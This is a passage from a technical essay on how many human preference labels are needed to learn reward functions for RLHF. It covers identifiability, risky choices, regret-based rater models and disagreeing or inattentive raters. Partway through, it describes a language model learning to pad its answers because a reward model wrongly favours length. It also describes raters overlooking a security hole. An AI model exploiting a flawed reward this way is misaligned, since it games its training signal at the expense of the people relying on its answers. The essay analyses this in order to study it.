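instead of d/n. For 5 features out of 100, k log(d/k) is 15, where d is 100. For 10 out of 10,000 it is 69, where d is 10,000. Irrelevant features therefore cost very little, even if the analyst doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

The method that achieves this rate must try every set of k features, and there are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 features from 10,000. A practical alternative is to fit all the weights with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. Its squared error falls as (k/n) log d if the compared features meet a condition that limits their overlap. Otherwise the guarantee is only the square root of that, so halving the squared error takes four times as many labels instead of twice as many. Yao and colleagues also report that sparse methods predict better on preference data for language models.

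A reward function takes more comparisons to learn when its features interact. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) gives the example of a shopper whose preferred shoe material changes when the price rises from $50 to $200. No weighted sum of price and material can describe this preference. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) adds a weight for every feature and every pair of features to the ideal-point model. With 100 features, this adds 5,050 numbers to the 100 that locate a person's ideal point. One person would have to make at least 5,150 comparisons, even if she could report exactly how much closer one item was to her ideal than the other. If 100 people shared the same interactions and differed only in their ideal points, about 151 comparisons each would be enough.

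### The cost of a wide reward range

The rates above leave out a constant that depends on the largest reward gap. In the guarantee by Yao and colleagues for sparse rewards, this constant grows by a factor of about 35 million when the largest possible gap rises from 1 noise unit to 10. That factor is a worst case, but it reflects the known difficulty of measuring large gaps where the link function is nearly flat.

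This matters for online RLHF, in which the model writes new answers during training and people label them. It matters most for questions with one correct solution, where almost every rater prefers the right answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the number of labels in every earlier guarantee for online RLHF grew exponentially with the reward range. Some researchers had conjectured that this might be unavoidable.

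Part of the problem is that several earlier methods compare each new answer with one from the original model. Suppose the original model's answers have a reward of 0, in noise units, and the improved model can write answers worth 10 or 11. Against the original model's answers, these win 99.995% and 99.998% of the time, so telling which is better would take hundreds of thousands of labels. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and the majority of 23 labels is right 99% of the time.

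Chen and colleagues therefore update the opponent. Their method, SE-POPO, divides training into intervals and takes the second answer in each pair from the model produced by the previous interval. It also encourages the model to try answers that might have a high win rate against this opponent, whereas earlier methods favoured those that might have a high reward. If an answer's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, it falls short of the best answer's reward by at most 20 times the reward range multiplied by the answer's shortfall in win rate. Converting a shortfall in win rate to one in reward then multiplies it by a factor proportional to the range instead of an exponential one, and the total number of labels grows only polynomially with the range. This resembles measuring a large gap between two models through intermediate ones, except that training produces the intermediate models.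 *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also avoids the exponential dependence by measuring success in win rates.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) bounds regret, the total reward lost during T rounds of training compared with the best model. Earlier bounds grew like √T but contained a factor exponential in the reward range divided by β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The new bound grows faster with T, like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), but depends only polynomially on everything else. With β = 1 and a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and the new power of T is 10,000, while the exponential factor for a reward range of 10 is about 22,000. The paper conjectures that any bound without the exponential factor must grow faster than √T. The result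 for SE-POPO doesn't settle this, because it concerns the number of labels needed to reach a good final model, not the reward lost during training.

Other analyses still depend on the range or assume it away:

- The regret bound in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains an extra factor of √κ, where κ is one divided by the link function's smallest slope. For a logistic curve and gaps of up to 10, this factor is about 150. The paper notes that earlier work avoided κ by assuming a linear link, which has no flat ends but, like uniform dither, covers only a limited range.
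- *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise scale is 1. No answer then beats another more than 73% of the time, so the problem can't arise.
- *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the possible rewards, the regret from failing to choose the best answer stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. But the analysis lets the trained model's probability for an answer differ from the original model's by a factor that is exponential in the largest reward.

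In the last result, as in choosing the best of ten drafts, errors in the size of the gaps don't matter as long as the best answer ranks first.

### Neural reward models

A neural reward model may have billions of parameters. If it had 7 billion and each needed 6.64 bits, training it at 0.16 bits per label would take nearly 300 billion labels. Reward models trained on far fewer labels still work.

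*On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) cites an extreme case in which a network with 5.9 million parameters was trained on comparisons among 80 images. It reached an AUC of 0.92 on a test set, so it scored a random positive example above a random negative one 92% of the time. Eighty images form 3,160 pairs. If people judged each pair once, the labels contained at most 3,160 bits, or about one bit for every 1,900 parameters.

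The parameter count is a poor measure of complexity because many settings of the parameters give almost the same reward function. In Fano's inequality, M is the number of reward functions that the analyst has to tell apart. A large network that strongly favours simple functions may need few labels, but it may need many if the true reward is not one of those functions.

Pretraining on text teaches a language model to represent differences in topic, tone and correctness, which leaves much less to learn from the labels. Yao and colleagues treat the model without its last layer as a fixed list of features, so the labels are needed only to determine the weights in a new last layer. In Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, that layer has about 512 weights. Measuring 512 weights to 1% takes 3,400 bits, which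 requires at least 21,000 labels. If only 10 of the weights matter, the minimum is about 840 labels.

A small last layer also makes it practical to choose which comparisons to ask for. To find which weights are still uncertain, Cercola and colleagues compute a table with one entry for every pair of parameters. The table has about 262,000 entries for 512 parameters, but it would have about 5 quadrillion for all 70 million parameters of the small language model they used. They pair the answer that currently looks best with either another strong answer or the one against which its chance of winning is most uncertain. On a standard two-dimensional test problem, an equal mix of these two rules needed the fewest comparisons.

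However, pretraining supplies features but not the weights that people give them. A model may represent both politeness and accuracy well without representing how much accuracy a rater would give up for politeness. It may also lack a feature that matters. If two answers have the same representation, a new last layer must give them the same reward, whatever the labels. Developers often train the earlier layers as well, which lets the features change, so the bounds for a fixed list of features no longer apply.

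### Where no comparison reaches

Suppose that in every compared pair, the answer with more correct facts is also longer, by one unit of length for each extra fact. The labels can then reveal at most the sum of the weights on facts and length. A reward of 1 per fact and 0 per unit of length gives the same difference in reward for every pair as 0 per fact and 1 per unit of length. The two rewards therefore predict the same win rates under any link function, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. But only the second reward gives a higher score to an answer that has been padded to make it longer without adding facts.

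The usual measures of error can hide this. Yao and colleagues measure error only on the pairs that raters compared, and their lower bound depends on the number of independent directions in which those pairs differ, not on the number of features. A reward model can have almost no error by this measure and still badly misjudge padded answers.

Ge and colleagues guarantee a limit on the error in the weights themselves only if the feature differences vary by some minimum amount in every direction. If the part of length that varies independently of facts has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, measuring length's separate effect takes about 100 times as many labels. If length never varies independently of facts, the guarantee doesn't apply.

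Comparing the same answers repeatedly doesn't help either. Fifty answers have at most 49 independent feature differences, so even unlimited labels on all their pairs can't determine 100 weights. The guarantee from Kadıoğlu and colleagues requires enough distinct items as well as enough comparisons, and the number of items must grow at least in proportion to the number of features.

Some undetermined weights don't matter. Xu and Davenport point out that if a combination of features has no effect on someone's preferences, comparisons can't reveal where her ideal point lies along it, but nobody needs to know. In the padding example, by contrast, the weight on length could affect preferences a great deal, but it is undetermined because no pair in the data tests it.

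Comparisons constrain a neural network's reward even less, since adding any function that is zero on all the compared answers doesn't change how well the reward fits the labels. The network's scores for other kinds of answers depend on its pretrained features and on the training procedure. Those scores may be accurate, but we can't check them against the labels.

Online RLHF reduces the problem because raters see what the model currently writes. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer it to training on a fixed dataset, whose answers limit what the model can learn. If the reward model wrongly favours length, the language model starts to pad its answers, raters compare padded answers with concise ones, and their labels correct the reward model's weight on length. This works only for answers that the model produces while people are still labelling.

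## Choosing between a safe and a risky action

Knowing the order of the rewards is enough to pick the best of ten drafts, but not to choose between actions whose results depend on chance, because that requires weighing a possible gain against a possible loss. It is also not enough when training has to trade better answers to one prompt against worse answers to another.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives −10 half of the time and a win the other half. If the win is worth 9, the risky action averages −0.5, which is worse than the safe action. If the win is worth 11, it averages +0.5, which is better. But a rater who compares the three outcomes without error gives the same labels in both cases, preferring the win to the safe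 outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. A reward model that values the win at 9 when it is worth 11 therefore fits any number of these labels perfectly and still leads to the wrong action.

### What errors reveal about the win

Now suppose the rater's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1. The rater prefers the win to the safe outcome with probability 0.99988 if the win is worth 9 and 0.99998 if it is worth 11. The rater therefore chooses the safe outcome by mistake about once in 8,100 labels in the first case and once in 60,000 in the second. An analyst who knows the noise scale needs about 106,000 labels to tell the cases apart with 99% reliability. Among those labels, the analyst can expect about 13 errors if the win is worth 9 and about 2 if it is worth 11, and so concludes that it is worth 9 if there are six or more.

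With a noise scale of 10, the two probabilities are 0.71 and 0.75, and about 2,750 labels are enough. (At 4.2, the best noise scale for measuring a gap of 10, she would need about 1,200.)

The analyst doesn't need to know the noise scale if it is the same for both comparisons. Write w for the value of the win and s for the noise scale. The log odds of the win over the safe outcome are w/s, and those of the safe outcome over the loss are 10/s. Dividing the first by the second gives w/10, which does not depend on s. The risky action is better if this ratio is above 1, meaning that people choose the win over the safe outcome more often than they choose the safe outcome over the loss. With a noise scale of 10, checking this takes about 11,000 labels, split evenly between the two comparisons.

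Because the odds are even, this check depends only on which gap is larger, so it works with any increasing link function. With uneven odds, the shape of the curve matters again. Suppose the risky action wins only one time in five, so the win must be worth 40 to break even. If its true value is 45 and the noise scale is 10, people will prefer the win to the safe outcome in 98.9% of comparisons, and the safe outcome to the loss in 73.1%. An analyst who assumes Thurstone's curve would estimate the win at 37 and wrongly reject the gamble.

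A small change in the noise scale can also reverse the decision. Suppose the odds are even again and the win is worth 11, but raters judge losses slightly more consistently, with a noise scale of 9 instead of 10. The log odds are then 1.1 for the win over the safe outcome and 1.11 for the safe outcome over the loss. The analyst estimates the win at 9.9 and picks the safe action, and more labels only make her more confident. The noise in Arena's votes varied by much more than this between related and unrelated models. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that no method will get its assumptions about human psychology exactly right, so we should trust only methods that tolerate moderate errors.

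### Changes in reward that labels can't detect

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of what unlimited comparisons determine in tasks with many steps, each with its own reward. A trajectory is a complete course of events, and a fragment is a part of one. The return is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory or fragment, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The paper's Boltzmann comparisons are Bradley–Terry comparisons with the return in place of the reward.

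They describe what the labels leave open by listing the ways in which someone could change the reward function without changing the labels:

- Masking changes the rewards of certain steps in any way at all. The steps may be impossible in the task, or unreachable from any starting point.
- Positive linear scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping gives each state s a credit Φ(s), with zero credit for states that end the task. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a whole trajectory these terms cancel, except for the credit of the starting state. If every starting state has the same credit k, every return falls by k and no comparison between whole trajectories changes.
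- A zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps the order of the step rewards, and the new reward for a step is zero exactly when the old one was.

| What the rater compares | Errors | Changes that the labels can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Boltzmann | Masking of impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories from the start | Boltzmann | Potential shaping with equal starting credit, masking of unreachable steps |
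| Fragments | None | Masking of impossible steps, scaling and, in some tasks, every zero-preserving monotonic transformation |
| Whole trajectories from the start | None | Potential shaping with equal starting credit, scaling, masking of unreachable steps, and possibly others |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories | None | Potential shaping with equal starting credit, scaling, masking of unreachable steps |

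Scaling is missing from the Boltzmann rows because the theorems take the noise scale as given.

Raising the win from 9 to 11 is a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, because the loss stays below zero, the safe outcome stays at zero and the win stays above it. Noiseless labels can't reveal this change, but Boltzmann labels can. Skalse and colleagues warn that the Boltzmann results depend very heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on unlimited data. Debreu's theorem makes this somewhat less of a concern, but it needs many intermediate items, and the risky example has only three outcomes.

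Only comparisons between fragments of different lengths can reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Knox and colleagues consider a robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If we add 2 to every step's reward, the robot gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Yet comparisons between fragments of equal length don't change, with or without noise, because the added points cancel. In the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, a rater can also compare one step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the rater makes Boltzmann errors, how often they prefer the step reveals its reward, measured in units of the noise.

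Noiseless comparisons can also reveal the sizes of rewards if the rater judges combinations of outcomes. Suppose γ is 0.95 and she compares a win followed by a loss with two safe outcomes. The discounted loss is worth −9.5, so the combination is worth −0.5 if the win is worth 9 and 1.5 if it is worth 11. A single errorless label separates the two cases. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only in zero point and unit.

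The rater must therefore be able to judge trajectories that the task doesn't allow. Skalse and Abate note that the result can fail if she compares only possible trajectories, for instance in a task that branches like a tree and gives no reward after a branch ends. The choice between a safe and a risky action is such a task, because it ends after one step, so a win can never follow a loss.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

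Knox and colleagues call an algorithm's reliance on noise with such a specific structure an "undesirable crutch." In the risky example, more careful raters would be less useful, because reducing the noise scale from 10 to 1 multiplies the number of labels needed by almost 40.

Their alternative changes what raters are supposed to judge. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. But suppose one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty, so its sum is higher, although most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far the behavior falls short of the best possible decisions. The regret of taking action a in state s is

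regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the expected return from s if every action is optimal, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the first action is a and all later ones are optimal. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. The difference between two clips' regrets then replaces the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, with the lower regret favored.

In the risky example with a win of 11, the risky action has a regret of 0 and the safe action 0.5. One label from a noiseless rater who judges by regret is therefore enough to reveal the best action. She prefers a clip of the risky action to a clip of the safe one, even if the risky action lost. If the win is 9 instead, she prefers the safe clip, even if the risky action won.

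The general proof uses the fact that a clip's regret is never negative and is zero exactly when every action in the clip is optimal. If raters have compared all possible clips, the top-ranked clips contain all the optimal actions and no others. Two reward functions that produce the same labels therefore have the same top-ranked clips and the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions). The proof works without noise in the labels, and if there is noise, raters only have to prefer the clip with the lower regret more than half of the time.

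However, the theorem guarantees the right decisions only in the task where raters gave the labels. Regret depends on the risky action's average reward, so at even odds, a win of 11 with a loss of 10 produces the same regret labels as a win of 2 with a loss of 1, with or without noise. If the chance of winning falls to 40%, the risky action averages −1.6 in the first case and +0.2 in the second, so the best action depends on which case is true, and the old labels can't settle that. Skalse and colleagues call a change to the reward that preserves such averages S′-redistribution. They show that if such changes don't affect the labels, the learned reward may be essentially arbitrary wherever a new task has different odds. Boltzmann comparisons of the outcomes themselves would distinguish the two cases.

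The regret model also assumes that raters can recognize optimal behavior. In the risky example, a rater who sees only a loss has to know the odds and the size of the possible win, then judge the decision rather than the bad luck. The regret model can get cardinal information from noiseless comparisons because the rater weighs the gain against the loss. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic where people lack expertise. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the interface influence which they judge.

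The researchers tested the model on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had first learned the rewards as sums of money and then compared short clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The average prediction penalty (the same logarithmic penalty used to train reward models) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the model based on summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. These penalties correspond to giving the recorded choice a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

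So regret described these people somewhat better, but each of the van's moves could have only one result. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would prefer a good gamble after just seeing it lose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the two models agree completely if each action can have only one result and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

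### Comparing lotteries

We could also ask the rater about the gamble before anyone knows how it turns out. Suppose she chooses between the safe outcome and a lottery that gives the win with probability q and the loss otherwise. If she judges lotteries by their average reward, she is indifferent when

q × w − (1 − q) × 10 = 0, or q = 10/(w + 10).

The risky and safe actions are equally good when the probability of winning, q, is 53% for a win of 9 and 48% for a win of 11. One comparison at q = 50% therefore distinguishes the two cases if the person answers without error. The analyst can also estimate the size of the win by adjusting q after each answer to halve the remaining range. Ten answers locate the break-even q to within 0.001 and a win of about 11 to within about 0.04.

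The probability q works like the threshold in an adaptive one-bit sensor. Comparing outcomes without error gives the analyst nothing similar to adjust.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s the conditions under which such a scale exists. The rater must be able to compare any two lotteries, and her preferences must be transitive. They must also be continuous, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. They must also satisfy independence, so that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion never reverses her preference between them. She then chooses as if maximizing the average of a utility function, which is unique except for its zero and unit.

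*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses such questions to learn a whole utility function for money. The utility of the worst amount is set to 0 and the best to 1. Each question offers a choice between a sure amount and a lottery over the best and worst amounts. The method picks the sure amount whose utility is most uncertain and sets the lottery's probability of the best amount to the midpoint of that utility's possible range, so either answer halves the range. In the paper's example, the amounts run from 0 to 1, and the first question compares a sure 0.1 with a 55% chance of 1.

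Chen and colleagues prove that the remaining functions converge to the true one if the utility function has limited slope and is concave (risk-averse). After m questions, the error is below 40L log₂(m)/m, where L is the largest possible slope. This guarantee is weak, since with L = 10, as in the example, it rules out nothing until about 4,900 questions. The method also assumes that the person never errs, and one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true function.

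An analyst can still use noisy answers to lottery questions by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. The next table gives the number of labels needed to choose correctly between the safe and risky actions with 99% reliability, when the win is worth either 9 or 11. The last column assumes that the rater judges the lottery by its average reward, with the same noise scale as for outcomes.

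| Noise scale | Win against safe outcome, scale known | Both outcome pairs, scale unknown | Even-odds lottery against safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never enough | Never enough | 1 |
| 1 | 106,000 | 770,000 | 90 |
| 10 | 2,750 | 11,000 | 8,700 |

With little noise, the lottery question needs far fewer comparisons, because the rater's answer directly gives the decision rather than indirect evidence about the size of a gap. With heavy noise, this advantage mostly disappears, because the lottery's average differs from the safe outcome by only 0.5, while the two possible wins differ by 2.

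Real choices between gambles may not follow the assumptions in the last column, since Loomes and Sugden's data were inconsistent with expected utility plus noise that depends only on the gap. Tasks with many steps add another difficulty. Someone might prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. In a one-step task, we can represent this preference by assigning lower utility to the 11. But Skalse and Abate show that ordinary step-by-step rewards generally can't represent such caution about the total, because the right choice may depend on how much reward someone has already collected.

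### Acting when several rewards fit

If the labels can't single out one reward function, the analyst still has to choose an action. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and treat it as the truth. They propose keeping the whole set, called the feasible set, and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over it. When the task is to choose actions, the loss is the shortfall from the best policy under a given reward function.

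In the risky example, suppose the labels show only the order of the outcomes, but the analyst assumes the win is worth at most 20. If she always takes the safe action and the win is worth 20, she gets 5 less on average than she would from the risky action. If she always takes the risky action and the win is worth almost nothing, she gets almost 5 less on average than she would from the safe one. Choosing each half of the time limits this average loss to 2.5. If she assumes an upper limit of 30 instead, she should take the risky action two thirds of the time, and the worst average loss is 3.3. How often she should take the risky action depends on the upper limit, which she can't learn from the labels.

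A more cautious rule maximizes the worst average reward instead of minimizing the worst shortfall. It always chooses the safe action here, even if the win could be worth a million, because the win could also be worth almost nothing. Chen and colleagues warn that such a rule can be too conservative when many utility functions remain possible. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses the shortfall between a policy and the best one under each plausible reward. Randomizing can help under the cautious rule too. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the guaranteed return is proportional to the smaller of the two actions' probabilities, so the best policy chooses each action half the time.

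Lazzati and Metelli also report the worst remaining loss, which shows whether the feedback is good enough for its purpose. In their simulation, a person called Alice assigns values to three objects on a road, and an algorithm estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, the differences consistent with this feedback range from −0.62 to 1.02, so it is still uncertain which policy is better. The algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary choice from that range could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

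This kind of calculation also helps to decide whether more labels are worth buying. If the analyst knows that the win is worth between 9 and 11, choosing the wrong action loses at most 0.5 points of reward on average, and randomizing equally between the two actions reduces the worst average loss to 0.25. With a known noise scale of 10, distinguishing a win of 9 from one of 11 would take 2,750 labels, which is worthwhile only if the choice will come up often or each point of reward is valuable.

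## Raters who differ in values and attention

The calculations so far assume that one person with a fixed noise scale gave all the labels. Real datasets pool labels from many people, who may want different things and who don't examine every pair equally closely. Both differences produce conflicting labels, as random error does, so an analyst who treats all the conflict as random error can get the size of a reward gap wrong, and sometimes its sign.

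Suppose 100 people each compare answers A and B once, and 73 choose A. The table gives four populations that would produce this split on average.

| Population | Average preference | How often a person's two answers would agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone favors A by 1, with a noise scale of 1 | A by 1 | 61% |
| 73 favor A by 1 and 27 favor B by 5, without error | B by 0.62 | 100% |
| 73 favor A by 5 and 27 favor B by 1, without error | A by 3.38 | 100% |
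| 46 favor A by 1 without error, and 54 have no preference and choose at random | A by 0.46 | 73% |

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the split into a gap of 1.0 noise units in favor of A, whichever population produced it. Asking everyone the same question again on another day would help tell the populations apart, because the last column differs between some rows. But it would not separate the second row from the third, because the raters in both are consistent and reveal only which answer they favor.

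If the raters made errors, an analyst could use each rater's error rate to infer the gap between the values she assigns to two options, but only relative to her own noise. To compare strengths of preference between raters, the analyst would also have to make an assumption about their noise scales that can't be tested with the labels.

### What a pooled fit estimates

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume for convenience that everyone has the same noise scale. Each person has her own reward function, and the goal is to recover the population's average. Choosing this goal lets a few strong preferences outweigh many weak ones. They defend the choice with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that a group must rank options by the sum of its members' utilities if it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, treats its members alike and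 is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are.

In one example, 70% of people like an option by one noise unit and 30% dislike it by M units. If M is 5, the average preference is 0.8 units against the option, yet 51.4% of labels favor it. Raising M to 100 moves the average to 29.3 units against, but 51.2% of labels still favor the option. The objectors almost never choose it even when M is 5, so stronger objections can hardly change the labels.

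For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Aouad and colleagues derive what a pooled Bradley–Terry fit converges to. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to the average over people of

(the person's mean p(1−p)) × (the person's weights),

where p is her probability of choosing the first answer in a pair. The factor p(1−p) is small for people with strong preferences, whose choices are easy to predict, so the fit gives their weights less influence.

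Suppose half of the raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the other half care only about warmth, with a weight of 10. On average, warmth matters ten times as much as accuracy. If the feature differences are independent and have variance 1, the mean of p(1−p) is about 0.207 for the accuracy group and 0.039 for the warmth group, so the pooled fit gives warmth only 1.9 times the weight of accuracy. If one answer is three points more accurate than another but one point less warm, the raters' average reward for it is 3.5 lower, but the pooled fit gives it the higher score.

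Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, the influence of the people who care most levels off at a fixed amount, although they write that the fit ignores these people in the limit. However strongly the second group cares about warmth, the fitted weight on warmth never exceeds about 1.93 times the weight on accuracy.

### Following the majority on each pair

The usual penalty trains the model to match the win rates, which no single set of weights can do when people differ. The sign estimator changes the penalty so that training favors the reward function that agrees with as many individual labels as possible. In the example, only 48% of people choose the more accurate answer, so a reward function that follows the majority ranks it lower, as the average does.

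The majority chooses the answer with the higher average reward whenever disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every rater whose gap exceeds the average gap by some amount, another's falls short by the same amount. If the average gap is zero, every rater who leans toward one answer has a counterpart who leans equally toward the other, so the votes split evenly. Raising everyone's gap from there makes everyone more likely to choose the first answer, so the majority shifts to it. This holds for any increasing link function that treats the two answers alike, not only the logistic curve.

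Two groups of equal size always satisfy the condition, because they are equally far from the average. The condition fails for the population with 73 mild supporters of A and 27 strong supporters of B, where the 73 are 1.62 above the average gap and the 27 are 4.38 below it. The majority favors A while the average favors B. The sign estimator picks the majority's choice, so it is wrong here and in the 70–30 example.

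In general, the sign estimator recovers only the order of the answers. If the reward is a weighted sum, it also recovers the relative sizes of the weights, provided the compared pairs vary enough in every direction. Its error falls as 1/n^(1/3) with n labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people chosen from more than 2,500 "digital twins", each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each twin's survey answers and had it estimate the probability that the person would prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted each twin's weights on 2,880 features to these probabilities, treated the fitted weights as the true ones, and used them to simulate labels.

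With 200,000 labels, the pooled Bradley–Terry weights pointed 63 degrees away from the true average weights, and the sign estimator's pointed 41 degrees away. The Bradley–Terry order contradicted the population's average preference on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator's order did so on 8%. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between the twins by raising the spread of their weights from 0.59 to 2.05 times the average, these shares rose to 18% and 11%. The sign estimator also beat a method that uses rater identities to sort people into two, three or five groups with separate reward functions.

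The method's main assumption is that raters' disagreements are symmetric. Nothing forced the twins' disagreements to be symmetric, so the method tolerates some violation of this assumption. But the twins' preferences came from a language model, and two random twins differed by only about 10 percentage points on a random pair. Nobody has shown that real raters differ in the same way.

### Asking each person twice

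The sign estimator doesn't require a record of which labels came from the same person. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) ask what the analyst could learn by giving each person more than one comparison. They describe each person by a list of feature weights, θ, and assume the analyst can construct a comparison in any direction of feature space.

One label per person is enough to find the average weights. Suppose first that a single person, with weights θ, labels comparisons in random directions of length 1. If we replace each direction in which she rejects the first answer with zero and then average, the result is c·θ by symmetry, where c depends only on the number of features (for two features it is 1/π). If each label comes from a different person, the same calculation gives c times the population's average θ. The number of people needed grows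 like d/ε² for d features and an error of ε.

One label per person is enough here, though it couldn't settle even the sign of the average preference between A and B, because Ge and colleagues give every θ a length of 1, so everyone cares equally strongly overall. They do this because rankings don't reveal anyone's scale. If 27 people care five times as much as the rest about everything, their weights still count as if they cared the same. Under this assumption, even the ordinary pooled fit finds the right direction if the feature differences are normally distributed and vary equally in all directions, because everyone's mean p(1−p) is then the same.

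One label per person can't show how much people disagree. Suppose that in one population, half want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about humor. In another, half want jokes, half dislike them, and nobody cares about formality. In both populations, every comparison that involves the disputed feature splits 50–50. People are indifferent in the other comparisons, so those also split evenly if people guess.

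Two labels per person tell these populations apart. Each person judges two pairs, each containing a formal and an informal answer. The formal answer is funnier in one pair and less funny by the same amount in the other. People who care only about formality choose the formal answer both times or neither time, while people who care only about humor choose it exactly once.

Ge and colleagues prove that two labels per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, as is one graded answer per person, such as whether A is much better than B. An analyst can use this distribution to avoid answers that half of the people love and the rest hate. One of their criteria is the average reward minus a multiple of the standard deviation of people's rewards. The number of people needed to estimate that standard deviation from two labels each grows only slightly faster than the number of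 features. Finer details are impractical to estimate from two labels each. For 100 features, their guarantee for estimating the third moments, which describe how lopsided the distribution is, requires about 10²² people with two labels each, ignoring constant factors, but only about 10,000 with three.

### Unreliable raters or different values

Many methods assume instead that all raters share one reward function but differ in how well they judge it. In Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, rater k has a trust value αₖ, and

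P(k chooses 1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ(r₁ − r₂))).

A large positive trust value αₖ describes a careful rater, and zero describes one who guesses. A negative value describes a rater who systematically picks the worse option, so that rater's labels are useful once reversed. Training estimates the trust values and the reward function together, and raters don't have to judge the same pairs.

Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't show whether most raters are reliable and a few adversarial, or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. In simulations that met this condition, their method found the correct sign about 99% of the time.

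The labels also can't show why a rater has a particular trust value. A high value may come from strong preferences or from small errors. A rater with a negative αₖ may be sabotaging the data or may have the opposite values. If the 27 supporters of B disagreed with the other 73 on everything, the method would reverse their labels and conclude that all 100 people favor A. That conclusion is right if the 27 are sabotaging the data, but badly wrong if they are the people with the most at stake.

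An older approach assumes that a rater reports the opposite of her judgment with a fixed probability. This limits how often she picks the better option, however large the gap. When the gap is 10, a rater with αₖ = 0.5 picks the better option 99.3% of the time, but one who reverses 10% of her labels picks it only 90% of the time. An analyst who treated the second rater's labels as ordinary Bradley–Terry data would estimate the gap at 2.2. Raters with no preference limit win rates in the same way. If 54% of raters choose at random on every pair, no win rate can exceed 73%.

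### Attention that varies between pairs

Even a single rater with fixed values may examine some pairs more closely than others. Xing models this by writing

log odds of choosing 1 over 2 = default + attention × (r₁ − r₂).

The default covers anything that affects the choice regardless of the reward gap, such as the order of the answers. Attention is zero or positive and measures how strongly the gap affects the choice. If the default is zero, attention is one divided by the noise scale, so the model is Bradley–Terry with a separate noise scale for each pair.

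The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which each unit of information people gather before choosing takes effort. If a person weighs this effort against the benefit of choosing well, their log odds can have this form, with attention equal to one divided by the effort per unit of information. Xing treats the formula as a simplified model motivated by the theory, not as a general result of the theory.

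For example, two programs might look equally good, but one has a security hole that few raters would find. If the reward gap is 10 and attention is 0.01, the log odds are 0.1, and the better program wins 52.5% of the time. Two programs that differ only in the wording of a comment might have a gap of 0.1 and attention of 1, which gives the same win rate. A reward model trained on these labels would give the security hole no more weight than the comment's wording. Xing considers this especially dangerous for AI safety, where the worst faults may be the hardest to notice.

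### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

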